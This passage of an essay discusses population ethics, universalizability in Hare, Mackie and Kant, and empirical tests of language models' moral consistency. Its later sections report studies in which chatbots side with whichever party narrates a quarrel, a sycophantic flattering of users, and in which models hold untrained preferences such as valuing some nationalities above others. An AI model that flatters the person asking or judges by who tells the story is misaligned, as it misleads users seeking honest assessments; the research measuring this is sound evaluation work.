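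Person-affecting views, which seem to offer a gentler way out, can lead into the same circle. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. In Parfit's original version, the first ten people stay at 100 in A+, so Narveson could deny that adding the others was an improvement. But when the ten rise to 101, A+ is better for them, and his principle doesn't block the verdict that A+ beats A. It also allows that B beats A+, because the worse-off ten gain 39 each while the others lose only 21. And it implies that A beats B, because B is worse for the original ten and the others have no welfare in A to compare with. Huemer adds that such a view would count it as an improvement to make everyone alive slightly better off while creating ten billion people in constant agony.

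Raising the ten to 101 also weakens another reply, that the ranking of populations has gaps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* presents Parfit's version, adding worthwhile lives makes an outcome better or at least not worse. Parfit thought that A+ might be neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good, like the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. In that case, the fact that B is better than A+ shows only that B is not worse than A. "Not worse than" need not carry over from one round to the next when the ranking has gaps, so we can't conclude that the last population is not worse than the first. Someone can still claim a gap when the original ten gain something, but it is harder to say why their gain shouldn't decide the matter.

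One can also accept the addition and deny that B beats A+. The philosopher Theodore Sider described a theory that counts the best-off person's welfare in full, the next person's at a fraction k, the next at k², and so on. Extra good lives always add a little value, but their combined value has an upper limit. But the theory favors inequality. If k is one half, two people at welfare 50 are worth 75, while one at 60 and one at 35 are worth 77.5, despite having less total welfare. Sider rejected the theory for this reason.

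These theories between them give five of the six rankings that transitivity allows:

| Ranking, best first | Theory that gives it |
|---|---|
| B, A+, A | Total welfare, or a critical level below 42 |
| B, A, A+ | A critical level between 42 and 60 |
| A, B, A+ | Average welfare, or a critical level above 60 |
| A+, B, A | Sider's theory with k = 0.9 |
| A+, A, B | Sider's theory with k = 0.5 |
| A, A+, B | None of these |

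### Denying transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up transitivity. Temkin's idea that different considerations can matter in different comparisons fits this case well. The inequality in A+ is a real fault compared with B, because ten people have 41 when they could have had 80. It is hard to see whom the inequality harms compared with A, since those ten would otherwise not exist. If the inequality is worse in one comparison than in the other, A+ can be better than A and worse than B even though A is better than B.

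Rachels relies on a series of pleasures that begins with fifty years of ecstasy. Each later pleasure is slightly less intense but lasts much longer, and seems better than the one before. The series ends with an enormously long but very mild pleasure, and Rachels thinks that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy.

Huemer doesn't share that intuition and suspects it comes from our inability to grasp very long periods. If we replace the fifty years with one second of ecstasy, a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better. This is a good reason to doubt the intuition, though someone could reply that a second of ecstasy is too short to matter much.

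Huemer also gives two arguments for transitivity itself. One is the money pump, which works only if we should always prefer what is better. The other uses dominance. Suppose that, of four unrelated things, W is better than X, X than Y, Y than Z, and Z than W. Having both W and Y is then better than having both X and Z, because W is better than X and Y is better than Z. But having both X and Z is also better than having both W and Y, because X is better than Y and Z is better than W. Each pair would be better than the other, which is impossible.

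Anyone who accepts circular rankings therefore has to restrict dominance as well. Temkin's view gives a reason to do so, because if the value of W depends on what we compare it with, we can't add up the results of separate comparisons. But dominance is about as hard to doubt as transitivity, so having to restrict it is a serious drawback.

If transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", as Broome holds, the definition rules out circular rankings. But Arrhenius (2022) notes in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* that this depends on what "better" means. Some philosophers have defined "A is better than B" as "we ought to prefer A to B". In that sense, "better" may not be transitive if what we ought to choose or prefer depends on the available options.

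Parfit gave an example in which whether an act is permissible depends on the other options available. If a woman can either have a child with a mild disability or have no child, we may think that either choice is permissible. But if she could also have the same child without the disability, it would be wrong to have the child with the disability.

But Arrhenius argues that giving up transitivity doesn't remove the paradox. If A+ beats A, B beats A+ and A beats B, then whichever population we choose, we could have chosen a better one. This violates a requirement he calls Maximality, that any set of populations contains at least one that is not worse than any other. Maximality is weaker than transitivity. If it fails here, someone who believes an act is right only if no alternative has a better outcome must conclude that all three choices are wrong. She could say instead that none of the three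 is right or wrong. But then if we add a fourth option in which everyone has a terrible life, she can't say that choosing it is wrong either.

He also gives a version of the paradox without the word "better". Suppose we can choose the ten people at 100 (A), the ten at 101 with 990 at 1 (A+), the 1,000 at 3 (Z), or 1,000 people at 4.

1. It is wrong to choose Z, because the same number of people could each have had 4.
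2. If it is wrong to choose Z, it is wrong to choose A+, which has the same number of people, less welfare and less equality.
3. If it is wrong to choose A+, it is wrong to choose A, where the original ten are worse off and nobody else exists.
4. If it is wrong to choose A, it is wrong to choose the 1,000 people at 4, whose lives are barely worth living.

All four choices are then wrong. The step from A+ to A looks the weakest. A+ may be wrong because 990 people have 1 when they could have had 4, and nobody in A can make that complaint. Similarly, in Horton's case of the two children, it is wrong to save only one, but it doesn't follow that staying outside is wrong. Arrhenius agrees that Dominance Addition is questionable and says we can replace it with two conditions that are much harder to deny.

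### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that no ranking of populations satisfies certain sets of plausible conditions. The theorem of 2000 requires a complete ranking, so a philosopher could escape it by allowing gaps. The theorem of 2011 doesn't need completeness. It also doesn't need to assume that the Repugnant Conclusion is false, and it requires only that we can say whose life is better, without measuring by how much. Its five conditions are roughly these:

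- Of two populations of the same size, an equal one in which everyone is better off than anyone in the other is better.
- If enough people gain hugely, that is at least as good as a tiny gain for one other person.
- A slight loss for one person can be worth it to bring a large enough number of worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding them.
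- Whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

The total view breaks the last condition, because enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any amount of torment. A critical-level view breaks the condition about adding good lives, as the example of 1,200 people at 9 showed. For a fixed group of people, some rankings always satisfied transitivity, dominance and impartiality. When population size can vary, no ranking meets all the conditions, and Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false.

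Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs of the theorems and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth. Some philosophers question the theorems' shared assumption that a finite number of slight reductions can turn a wonderful life into a terrible one. If some differences in welfare are too large to cross in this way, the theorems either fail or rely on conditions that are easier to doubt. But it is hard to say where such a break would come in a gradual series of lives from wonderful to terrible.

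### How much the Repugnant Conclusion should count

For decades, philosophers treated avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a test that any theory of population had to pass. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Broome, Greaves and Gustafsson, rejected this test in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed on three claims. A theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. We shouldn't doubt that ethics is coherent just because many plausible principles lead to that conclusion. A theory's other properties also matter and may prove decisive.

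The signatories don't endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about why the intuition against the conclusion should count for less. Some share Huemer's doubts about the intuition, and some take the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others point out that populations of the necessary size may never be possible, so theories that differ on the Repugnant Conclusion could have the same implications for every real decision. Some think the idea of a life barely worth living is too unclear to support a verdict. Late in his career, Parfit called his own earlier reasoning a mistake, arguing that we can't reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

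On this view, an examiner shouldn't fail an AI merely because its verdicts imply that Z is better than A. The examiner should give more weight to how the AI ranks other populations, such as whether it would rather add one life of torment than a thousand lives that are slightly good.

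## What universalizability rules out for a consistent fanatic

The verdicts on A, A+ and B did not depend on who the people were, so universalizability allows all eight combinations, including the two circles. It rules out more when one person's gain is another's loss and the judge is one of the two. R. M. Hare had this kind of case in mind in *Freedom and Reason* (1963).

### The debtor

Hare considered violating universalizability a logical mistake, but said that no moral conclusion follows from the requirement alone. To reach conclusions, he combined it with a claim about the word "ought", which he called prescriptivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare thought that "Ann ought to pay" entails the command "Let Ann pay". On this view, sincerely accepting the judgment means wanting Ann to pay, and wanting it more than anything that conflicts with it.

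His main example adapts a parable from the Gospel of Matthew. Ann owes money to Bob, Bob owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison.

1. Bob wants to imprison Ann, and is inclined to say that he ought to.
2. If he ought to, then by universalizability anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who doesn't pay.
3. Carl is in that position toward Bob, so Carl ought to imprison Bob.
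4. By prescriptivity, accepting this means accepting "Let Carl put me in prison".
5. Bob doesn't accept that, so he can't accept that he ought to imprison Ann.

Bob also can't fall back on the weaker claim that he may imprison her, unless he accepts that Carl may imprison him. The same constraint applies if Carl doesn't exist, because a principle stated in general terms also covers imaginary cases. Bob still has to ask what he would accept if he were the debtor.

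Hare's step from a principle to a command about oneself seems sound, because Bob's imprisonment is an instance of what Bob prescribed. The step may look suspicious in light of the encyclopedia's example of a man who decides to get drunk, knowing that everyone who gets drunk has a hangover, but doesn't thereby decide to have a hangover. But his hangover is only a side effect of what he decided to do.

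The claim about "ought" is easier to doubt, because people often think they ought to do something without having an overriding wish to do it. If Bob can sincerely believe that Carl ought to imprison him and still hope that Carl won't, he can keep his judgment about Ann. Hare replied that such people are either psychologically unable to act on their judgment or are using "ought" in a weakened sense.

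### The Nazi who accepts his own death

Hare tried the same argument on a Nazi who says that all Jews ought to be killed. If the Nazi learned that his own parents were Jewish, his principle would cover him too, because it names nobody. Hare thought that most Nazis would then give up the principle, but a few might say that they and their families should be killed too. He called such a person a fanatic, meaning someone who pursues an ideal no matter whom it harms, himself included. The fanatic satisfies both universalizability and prescriptivity. Hare admitted that his argument couldn't persuade him, and took comfort in how rare such people are.

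The debtor argument works because Bob doesn't want to go to prison, and it extends that aversion to Ann. The fanatic has no corresponding aversion to extend. Requiring rankings to be impartial would exclude him, but only by assuming that it doesn't matter who gets which share, which he denies.

Hare tried again in *Moral Thinking* (1981). By then, according to Coetzee's *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (1992), he had come to claim that rational agents must adopt utilitarian solutions to moral disputes. His new argument begins with the facts the Nazi has to know before he prescribes anything, including how badly each victim wants to live. Hare then adds the premise that you can't fully know how strongly someone wants something without coming to want it equally strongly for yourself, for the case in which you are in their situation with their wants. Allan Gibbard named this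 the Conditional Reflection Principle.

Given this premise, a Nazi who knows the facts still wishes that the Jews die, but for each of them he also wishes, as strongly as that person does, to live if he were in that person's position. A universal prescription covers all of these positions, so he has to weigh all the wishes together as though they were his. Suppose his wish for the killings has a strength of 10 and each of fifty victims wishes to live with a strength of 8. The total is 400 against 10, so he must give up his principle. He could keep it only if his hatred were stronger than his victims' combined wishes to live, and Hare thought no such hatred exists.

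Hare's premise that fully understanding a wish means sharing it is open to doubt. Bob may perfectly understand the craving he would have if he became addicted to heroin, perhaps because he was once an addict, and still want nobody to give him heroin in that case. The Nazi can say the same about the wish to live that he would have if he were Jewish. Hare could answer that someone who doesn't share the wish hasn't fully understood it. But that makes sharing the wish part of what "fully" means, so Hare would need another reason to think the Nazi is ignorant of anything.

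Hare also treats the Nazi's ideal as one more wish, to be weighed by its strength. But the Nazi thinks his ideal is correct, and that its claim on him doesn't depend on how strongly he feels about it. Weighing by strength also means that a million Nazis who each mildly wish a man dead could together outweigh his wish to live. Hare could respond to such cases with his distinction between two levels of moral thinking, which *Richard Hare*, an introduction to his work, traces from *Freedom and Reason* to *Moral Thinking*. In everyday life we should follow simple principles, such as never killing the innocent, and we should weigh everyone's preferences only when we step back to choose or revise those principles. This may explain why we recoil from the million Nazis case, but someone who weighs preferences by strength must still say the killing would be right if the Nazis' combined wishes really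 did outweigh the man's.

### Mackie's three stages

Hare's two books ask a judge to imagine different things. J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher, separated them in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), where he described three stages of universalization:

1. **Ignoring who people are.** A rich man who says that the rich should pay no tax passes if he says so about every rich person and not just about himself.
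2. **Imagining yourself in someone else's circumstances.** The rich man asks whether he would accept the rule if he were poor. He keeps his own tastes and ideals while he imagines this.
3. **Taking on other people's tastes and ideals too.** He looks for a rule that he could accept from every point of view.

In the debtor argument, Bob has to imagine being in someone else's circumstances. The Nazi can do this and still pass the universalizability test, because he keeps his ideal while he imagines being Jewish. The argument in *Moral Thinking* works against him only because it also requires him to take on the victims' wishes.

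Only the requirement to ignore who people are is strictly formal, since an examiner can check it from the wording of a principle. Whether Bob passes when he imagines being the debtor depends on what he can bring himself to accept. Taking on everybody's ideals requires a further moral decision about how much each side counts, because no rule fully satisfies both the Nazi and the people he wants to kill. Hare weights each wish by its strength, which is one possible decision.

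Mackie thought that the meaning of moral words clearly includes a requirement to ignore who people are, but he was less sure about the other parts of universalizability. He also pointed out that a rule about the meaning of words can't settle what anyone should do. If Bob says, "I'm putting Ann in prison because I want my money", he has made no moral judgment and hasn't contradicted himself.

### Principles that fit only their author

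Hegel objected to Kant that universalizability is an empty requirement, because almost any conduct fits some universal principle. Suppose Bob says that creditors ought to imprison their debtors if the creditor was born in Leeds on 3 March 1950 and lost a finger in a sawmill. The principle names no one, but it applies only to Bob. Bob's own creditor, Carl, was born in Hull, so it doesn't require Carl to imprison Bob. An examiner who looked only at real cases would never find two like cases that Bob had judged differently.

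Hare's appeal to imaginary cases deals with this trick. Bob has to consider a case in which Carl was born in Leeds on that day and lost the finger, while Bob did neither. Under the principle, Carl should then imprison Bob, who would mind prison just as much wherever he was born. The narrow wording therefore doesn't protect someone who wants to make an exception of himself, but it does make his answer harder to test. Carl's birthplace can't change, so Bob may dismiss the question, and an examiner has only his word for what he would accept.

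### Kant's universal law in formal logic

Kant instead asked whether you could will the principle you are acting on as a universal law. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns one reading of this test into a formal logic, as a step toward AI systems that can evaluate actions without a list of moral rules. On this reading, the test is whether your action would still achieve your purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted as you do, regardless of whether you would like to live under that law.

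Olson's main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and plans to borrow it from Jan with a promise to repay that she doesn't intend to keep. The system starts with three facts:

- Somebody else also wants money to travel.
- A promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, at least one other person would make one. Lenders would then stop believing promises, so Karli's would not get her any money. But she acts on the assumption that it will. She therefore wills both that her promise works and that it doesn't, which contradicts the logic's rule that nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. The system classifies her plan as impermissible without having a rule against lying.

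A similar proof forbids murdering a rival for a job to keep the job securely, because if everyone did this, somebody would murder Karli. But the system allows a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save her life, because that still works when every surgeon does it. A system with a simple rule against harm would need an added exception for surgery.

A weakness of the proof about promises is that it doesn't need the universal law. Under its third fact, a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust, so Karli's own promise is enough to produce the contradiction. Olson acknowledges that real promising survives occasional lies and plans to add terms such as "most" and "few" to the logic.

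To say that everyone does what Karli does, the logic has to define when two acts or two purposes count as the same. If every detail had to match, the universal law would be that everyone lies to Jan at the same time and place. Olson's definition keeps the general terms and replaces the names. Karli and any person named in her purpose become "anyone", while a person named only in the act becomes "someone". The universal law is then that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone.

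This rule stops Karli from exempting herself by name, but she can still exempt herself with a general description. Suppose she describes her purpose as getting a job ahead of a rival who once stole her bicycle. Karli has never stolen a bicycle, so nobody in the imagined world has that purpose toward her or murders her, and the contradiction disappears.

Olson prevents some of these tricks by leaving an act's circumstances out of the principle, because people could choose the circumstances to get the verdict they wanted. But people could still choose a description of the act for the same purpose. In Olson's example, someone could truthfully describe the murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, and the system might then permit it. Olson cites the philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill, who argue that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgment. So the logic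 reduces how much moral judgment people have to supply, but someone still has to decide which descriptions to allow, as Broome had to decide which of Maurice's evenings at home counted as the same.

The Nazi would pass Olson's test too, because his efforts would be more likely to succeed if everyone who wanted the Jews dead helped to kill them.

Olson credits Moshe Kroy with partly formalizing two of Kant's formulas in 1976, but says that Kroy's version of universal law is really the Golden Rule, because it asks what you would want others to do to you. In 2018 Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen formalized Kant's principle about treating people as ends. Olson objects that their verdicts depend on an informal notion of how an action affects someone. In 2022 Lavanya Singh formalized the same reading of universal law that Olson uses and checked the proofs with a program called Isabelle. Olson's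 system adds an account of why an action stops working when everyone does it.

### Caligula and the eccentrics

The Nazi has to accept a terrible consequence to stay consistent. In 1999 Gibbard described a character, Caligula, who doesn't seem to face one. Caligula wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible, and his aims are fully consistent with each other. If he makes moral judgments at all, he can say that everybody should cause as much suffering as they can, and agree that the next emperor should torture him.

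Gibbard was responding to Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist. Constructivists think that moral truths follow from what someone is committed to by valuing anything at all, rather than being out there for us to discover. Korsgaard argued that Caligula can't act for reasons without valuing himself as someone who chooses. She also argued that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private, so if Caligula's power to choose matters, his victim's does too, and the victim's pain gives Caligula a reason to stop.

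Gibbard thought that Caligula could value his own power to choose and nobody else's. The argument that he can't seems to depend on the claim that reasons can't be private, which goes well beyond universalizability. Caligula can agree that everyone, including his victims, has reason to value their own power to choose, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to value his victims' power to choose.

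Sharon Street, also a constructivist, answered differently in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. The title refers to a character of Derek Parfit's who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on the values they start with, so she accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture. She tries to make this easier to believe by describing such characters in detail. They turn out to be so unlike us that we should think of them as aliens, not as people who have made a mistake. We would still have every reason to stop Caligula. Actual cruel people usually care about things that their cruelty damages, so for them consistency counts against it.

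This is fairly convincing about people, because we know roughly what they care about. It is less reassuring about an AI, because the AI's starting values are part of what an examiner is trying to find out.

### One quarrel told by both sides

Language models often fail a much easier test than the ones the Nazi and Caligula pass. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe their quarrels and strangers decide whether they were at fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of eight language models with the forum's. In 42 percent of the cases where the forum blamed the narrator, the models didn't. GPT-4o, for example, sided with someone who had left trash bags hanging on a branch because the park had no bins.

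The models may have been flattering the person who asked, or they may have had different views about litter. To find out which, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, had the models judge each quarrel twice. They took 1,591 posts in which the forum had sided with the narrator and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. Each model then judged only whether the narrator of each version was at fault. Its score was the share of pairs in which it found neither narrator at fault.

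In one pair of scenarios, someone refused to help their mother after she told them "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o found neither at fault, while Google's Gemini found only the mother at fault.

Eleven models cleared both narrators in an average of 48 percent of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15 percent, GPT-5 in 22 percent and GPT-4o in 40 percent. The rates for the seven models with public weights ranged from 49 to 68 percent.

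GPT-4o cleared both the mother and the child, so it was wrong about at least one of them, whether the mother, the child or both were at fault. This reasoning doesn't rely on the forum's opinion, so it also works for someone who thinks the forum sided with the wrong person.

The reasoning assumes that somebody was at fault. A judge who saw the quarrel as a misunderstanding could consistently clear both parties, and the models had no way to answer that nobody was to blame. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing quarrels in which the forum had taken a clear side. The forum's labels also reduce it, because "not the asshole" conventionally means that the other person is, and users have a different label for quarrels in which nobody is at fault. If the models interpreted the label that way, their two verdicts contradict each other, but we can't be sure that they did.

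A flatterer could claim to follow the universal principle that whoever tells the story is in the right. This principle names nobody and treats all narrators alike. We can reject it because the quarrel was over before either party described it to a chatbot, and describing it can't change who was at fault. As with Herb's shares or the commander's targets, an examiner has to assume that a difference between cases doesn't matter. Here the difference is who tells the story, and hardly anyone would say that it matters.

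### What the scores leave out

A model that blamed both narrators every time would wrongly give them the same verdict whenever only one was at fault, yet it would get a perfect score of zero because it never cleared both. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would clear both narrators in about 25 percent of pairs. So Claude's and Gemini's scores of 15 percent don't show that they judged the other 85 percent of pairs consistently.

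Mechanical answers can also raise scores on other measures of consistency. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, scored four models on whether they applied the same values across several dilemmas, and cited universalizability as the reason for the measure. Llama 3.3 70B scored high because it kept repeating the same formulas. The scores are based on keyword counts, and Fukui describes the measures as exploratory and unvalidated.

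The role-swap test can also make a model look worse than it is, since the two narrators may not report the same facts. If the mother's version leaves out what she did before the argument, a careful judge may clear her on the evidence given. In a small audit of the data, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before answering, cleared both narrators in 49 percent of pairs, compared with 66 percent for DeepSeek V3.

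Some of the quarrels may also be close calls. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 scenarios altered in eleven ways. The models changed 12.4 percent of their verdicts, and verdicts that split the blame between the parties were the least stable. But chance probably doesn't explain most role-swap failures. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran 1,000 of the pairs three times each in the consumer apps of four newer chatbots. In 91 percent of cases, the chatbot sided with both parties in all three runs or in none.

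The results depended heavily on how the researchers accessed the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3 percent of pairs through the API, but in only 43.0 percent in DeepSeek's own app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. Companies add their own instructions and filters to their apps, but Klem and Peters couldn't determine what caused the differences. An examiner who wants to know what advice the public gets has to test the app.

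Flattery may also not be the whole explanation. If the models were only trying to please the person asking, their rates should fall when the posts are rewritten in the third person, so that the asker is no longer part of the quarrel. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40 to 35 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67 to 68. The models may have guessed that the user was the main character, or they may tend to believe whichever account they are given, as people often do when they hear only one side. The tendency is also hard to train away. Training by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues halved the changes of verdict caused by the order of the options, but left this failure almost as common as before.

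The role-swap test can't detect a fanatic. A model that always sides with landlords against tenants will clear the landlord and blame the tenant whichever of them tells the story, so it never contradicts itself by clearing both. To catch this bias, an examiner would have to keep the facts of the quarrel and swap which party is the landlord. If the verdict changed, the model could answer that landlords and tenants have different rights and duties. That would be a good answer in some quarrels, and the examiner would have to decide which ones.

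## Whether language models' stated values pass the tests

Some researchers have asked language models for thousands of comparisons to see whether the answers fit a single ranking of outcomes. Much of this work builds on *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They showed models descriptions of two outcomes at a time and made them choose the one they preferred. The 510 outcomes, in 30 categories, included receiving $1,000 and Texas letting people carry guns openly without a permit. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models' preferences are coherent, and more so in larger and more capable models.

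If that is right, it matters for safety because the rankings often include preferences nobody meant to train into the model, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

### Fitting a utility to each outcome

A model may choose differently when it gets the same question twice, so its choices can't simply be sorted into a list. Researchers instead use a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It supposes that the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The chance of choosing A over B is then

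P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its middle. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best match the observed choices.

Suppose a model chooses A over B 84 percent of the time, and B over C 84 percent of the time. If all three spreads are equal, the formula predicts that it will choose A over C about 98 percent of the time. If it chooses A over C only 60 percent of the time, no choice of averages and spreads fits these percentages. Its majority choices would still be transitive, so a good fit requires more than transitivity.

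The fit could easily fail, because it has to explain choices across 129,795 pairs with only 1,020 numbers, an average and a spread for each of the 510 outcomes. Any choices fit some utility function if we can redescribe the outcomes, but the researchers treat a statement as the same outcome whatever it is paired with.

Researchers check fitted utilities by testing whether they predict choices on pairs left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this for seven models and four kinds of outcome, concerning religions, animal species, countries and public policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the left-out choices on average, and 88.9 percent in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and outcome type.

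This shows that one number per outcome predicts most of a model's choices, but not that the number measures how much the model values the outcome. A model that always chose the longer statement would fit perfectly, with length as its utility. Choices are also easier to predict when the outcomes in most pairs are far apart in utility, so high accuracy partly reflects which outcomes the researchers chose.

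The options in a single question always form a transitive ranking, because a language model gives every possible next word a score s. It turns the scores into probabilities so that P(A)/P(B) = e^((s_A − s_B)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this is exactly how an economist would describe someone who maximizes utility plus random noise, with the scores as the utilities. A model can break transitivity only across questions, when an option's score changes with its position or with the option beside it.

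### Ladders of better and better outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, suspected that a good fit on a fixed list of outcomes proves too little, so they tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from a very deep recession to a very mild one. The model being tested compared every step of the 100 ladders they kept with the same 30 alternatives, choosing 20 times per pair, 10 times in each order.

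If a model prefers step 5 of a ladder to step 4, step 5 should beat any given alternative at least as often as step 4 does. The curve of the seven steps' win rates against one alternative should therefore never fall. When the models compared steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time, but only 59.5 percent of the win-rate curves never fell. That average covers 16 model configurations, including a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. Only 10.1 percent of the base model's curves never fell, and without it the average is 62.8 percent.

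Some of these falls make the model's preferences circular. Suppose a model prefers step 5 to step 4 and chooses step 4 over an alternative X 15 times out of 20, but chooses step 5 over X only 5 times out of 20. It then prefers 5 to 4, 4 to X, and X to 5. A fall from 19 wins to 18 also fails the test, but it doesn't create a circle.

Most of the curves rose overall, and a curve that never changes direction accounted for an average of 93 percent of the variation in the win rates. A step's position also helped predict held-out choices for about 95 percent of the ladders. So the models respond to how good a step is, but not reliably enough to keep all seven steps in order when they are compared with an outside alternative.

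### Who decides which step is better

The test assumes that each step is better than the one below it, a value judgment made mostly by two AI systems. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people revised 35 of them. GPT-5.5 then judged the steps, and a ladder stayed in the test only if GPT-5.5 agreed with its order at least 95 percent of the time and could reconstruct the full order from a shuffled list.

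This is harmless for a recession, but 29 of the 100 ladders concern American politics and policy, where people can reasonably want a moderate amount of something. Someone who favors a moderately strict privacy law could rank the middle of a ladder highest. Her win rates would rise and then fall along the ladder, so she would fail the test even though her preferences are coherent.

The models accepted the order themselves, which gives Ajayi and colleagues a good reply. Opus 4.6 agreed with the order 98 percent of the time in direct comparisons, so a fall in its win rates conflicts with its own answers and not just with someone else's ranking. The reply is strongest for steps that are far apart. An accuracy of 97.3 percent leaves about one wrong answer in the 42 questions on each ladder, and the mistakes are probably concentrated among neighboring steps, where most falls in win rate would also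 occur.

Another check asked GPT-5.5 whether each step changed only the property it was meant to change. Of the original 146 ladders, 9 clearly passed, 22 clearly failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check, so at least 91 of the final 100 did not clearly pass this one. If step 5 improves one thing but slightly worsens another, it may lose to some alternatives for a good reason.

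### Noise and flat curves

A model can also fail a strict test by chance. Suppose its true win rate rises evenly from 20 percent at step 1 to 80 percent at step 7, and each of its 20 answers is an independent draw. The measured curve would be free of dips only about 19 percent of the time. If the model were indifferent at every step, the figure would be about 0.2 percent. By comparison, 59.5 percent looks excellent.

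But the answers weren't independent draws, because the researchers set the temperature to zero. This makes a model give its most probable answer, so repeating a question mostly produces the same reply. That removes most of the random noise for models that answer immediately with a letter, but models that reason first may vary more between attempts.

A temperature of zero also exaggerates small differences. If a model assigns a 51 percent probability to preferring step 4 over X and a 49 percent probability to preferring step 5 over X, the win rate against X falls from 100 percent to 0, although the underlying probability fell by only two points. Ajayi and colleagues describe measures that count only dips too large to be chance, but they rest their main conclusion on the strict count. The repeated answers also affect their test for an upward trend, which treats 20 copies of one answer as 20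 separate observations.

The strict count can also be lenient, because flat curves pass. A model that always answered "A" would choose each step in exactly 10 of its 20 trials, so its curves would be flat and it would score 100 percent, although it would do no better than chance when the steps faced each other directly. A curve is also flat if the alternative beats all seven steps, as a cure for cancer might beat every version of a pleasant holiday. Those answers are sensible, but they are little evidence that the model can keep the steps in order. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, with 80.1 percent of its curves never falling, but only 58.0 percent showed a significant rise. At least 22 percent of its curves therefore passed without clearly rising.

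### Whether reasoning or size makes models more coherent

The table gives the share of curves that never fall, for the six models that took the test both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
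| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent and matters more than model size. The gains were large for the GPT-5.4 family but small for Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 got worse. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend by 9 to 12 percentage points, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves rather than better-ordered ones.

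Size made no consistent difference. The middle model of the GPT-5.4 family did best both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 scored with it. This counts against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale, but not decisively. The GPT-5.4 comparison covers only three sizes, and developers often train small models to copy the answers of large ones, which Ajayi and colleagues suggest may make a model's values more coherent. Larger models may also fit a utility function better on a fixed list of outcomes without doing better on ladders.

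Training after the initial stage seems to matter far more. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1 percent, against 79.5 percent for the finished model. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because the researchers read the base model's preferences directly from its probabilities, and two probabilities are almost never exactly equal. Where the finished model would produce a flat stretch, the base model produces small rises and falls, and any fall fails the test.

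The results also differed by subject. With reasoning on, 89 percent of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43 percent for religion and 39 percent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data, since people argue about religion and freedom more than about saving species. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because there were only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

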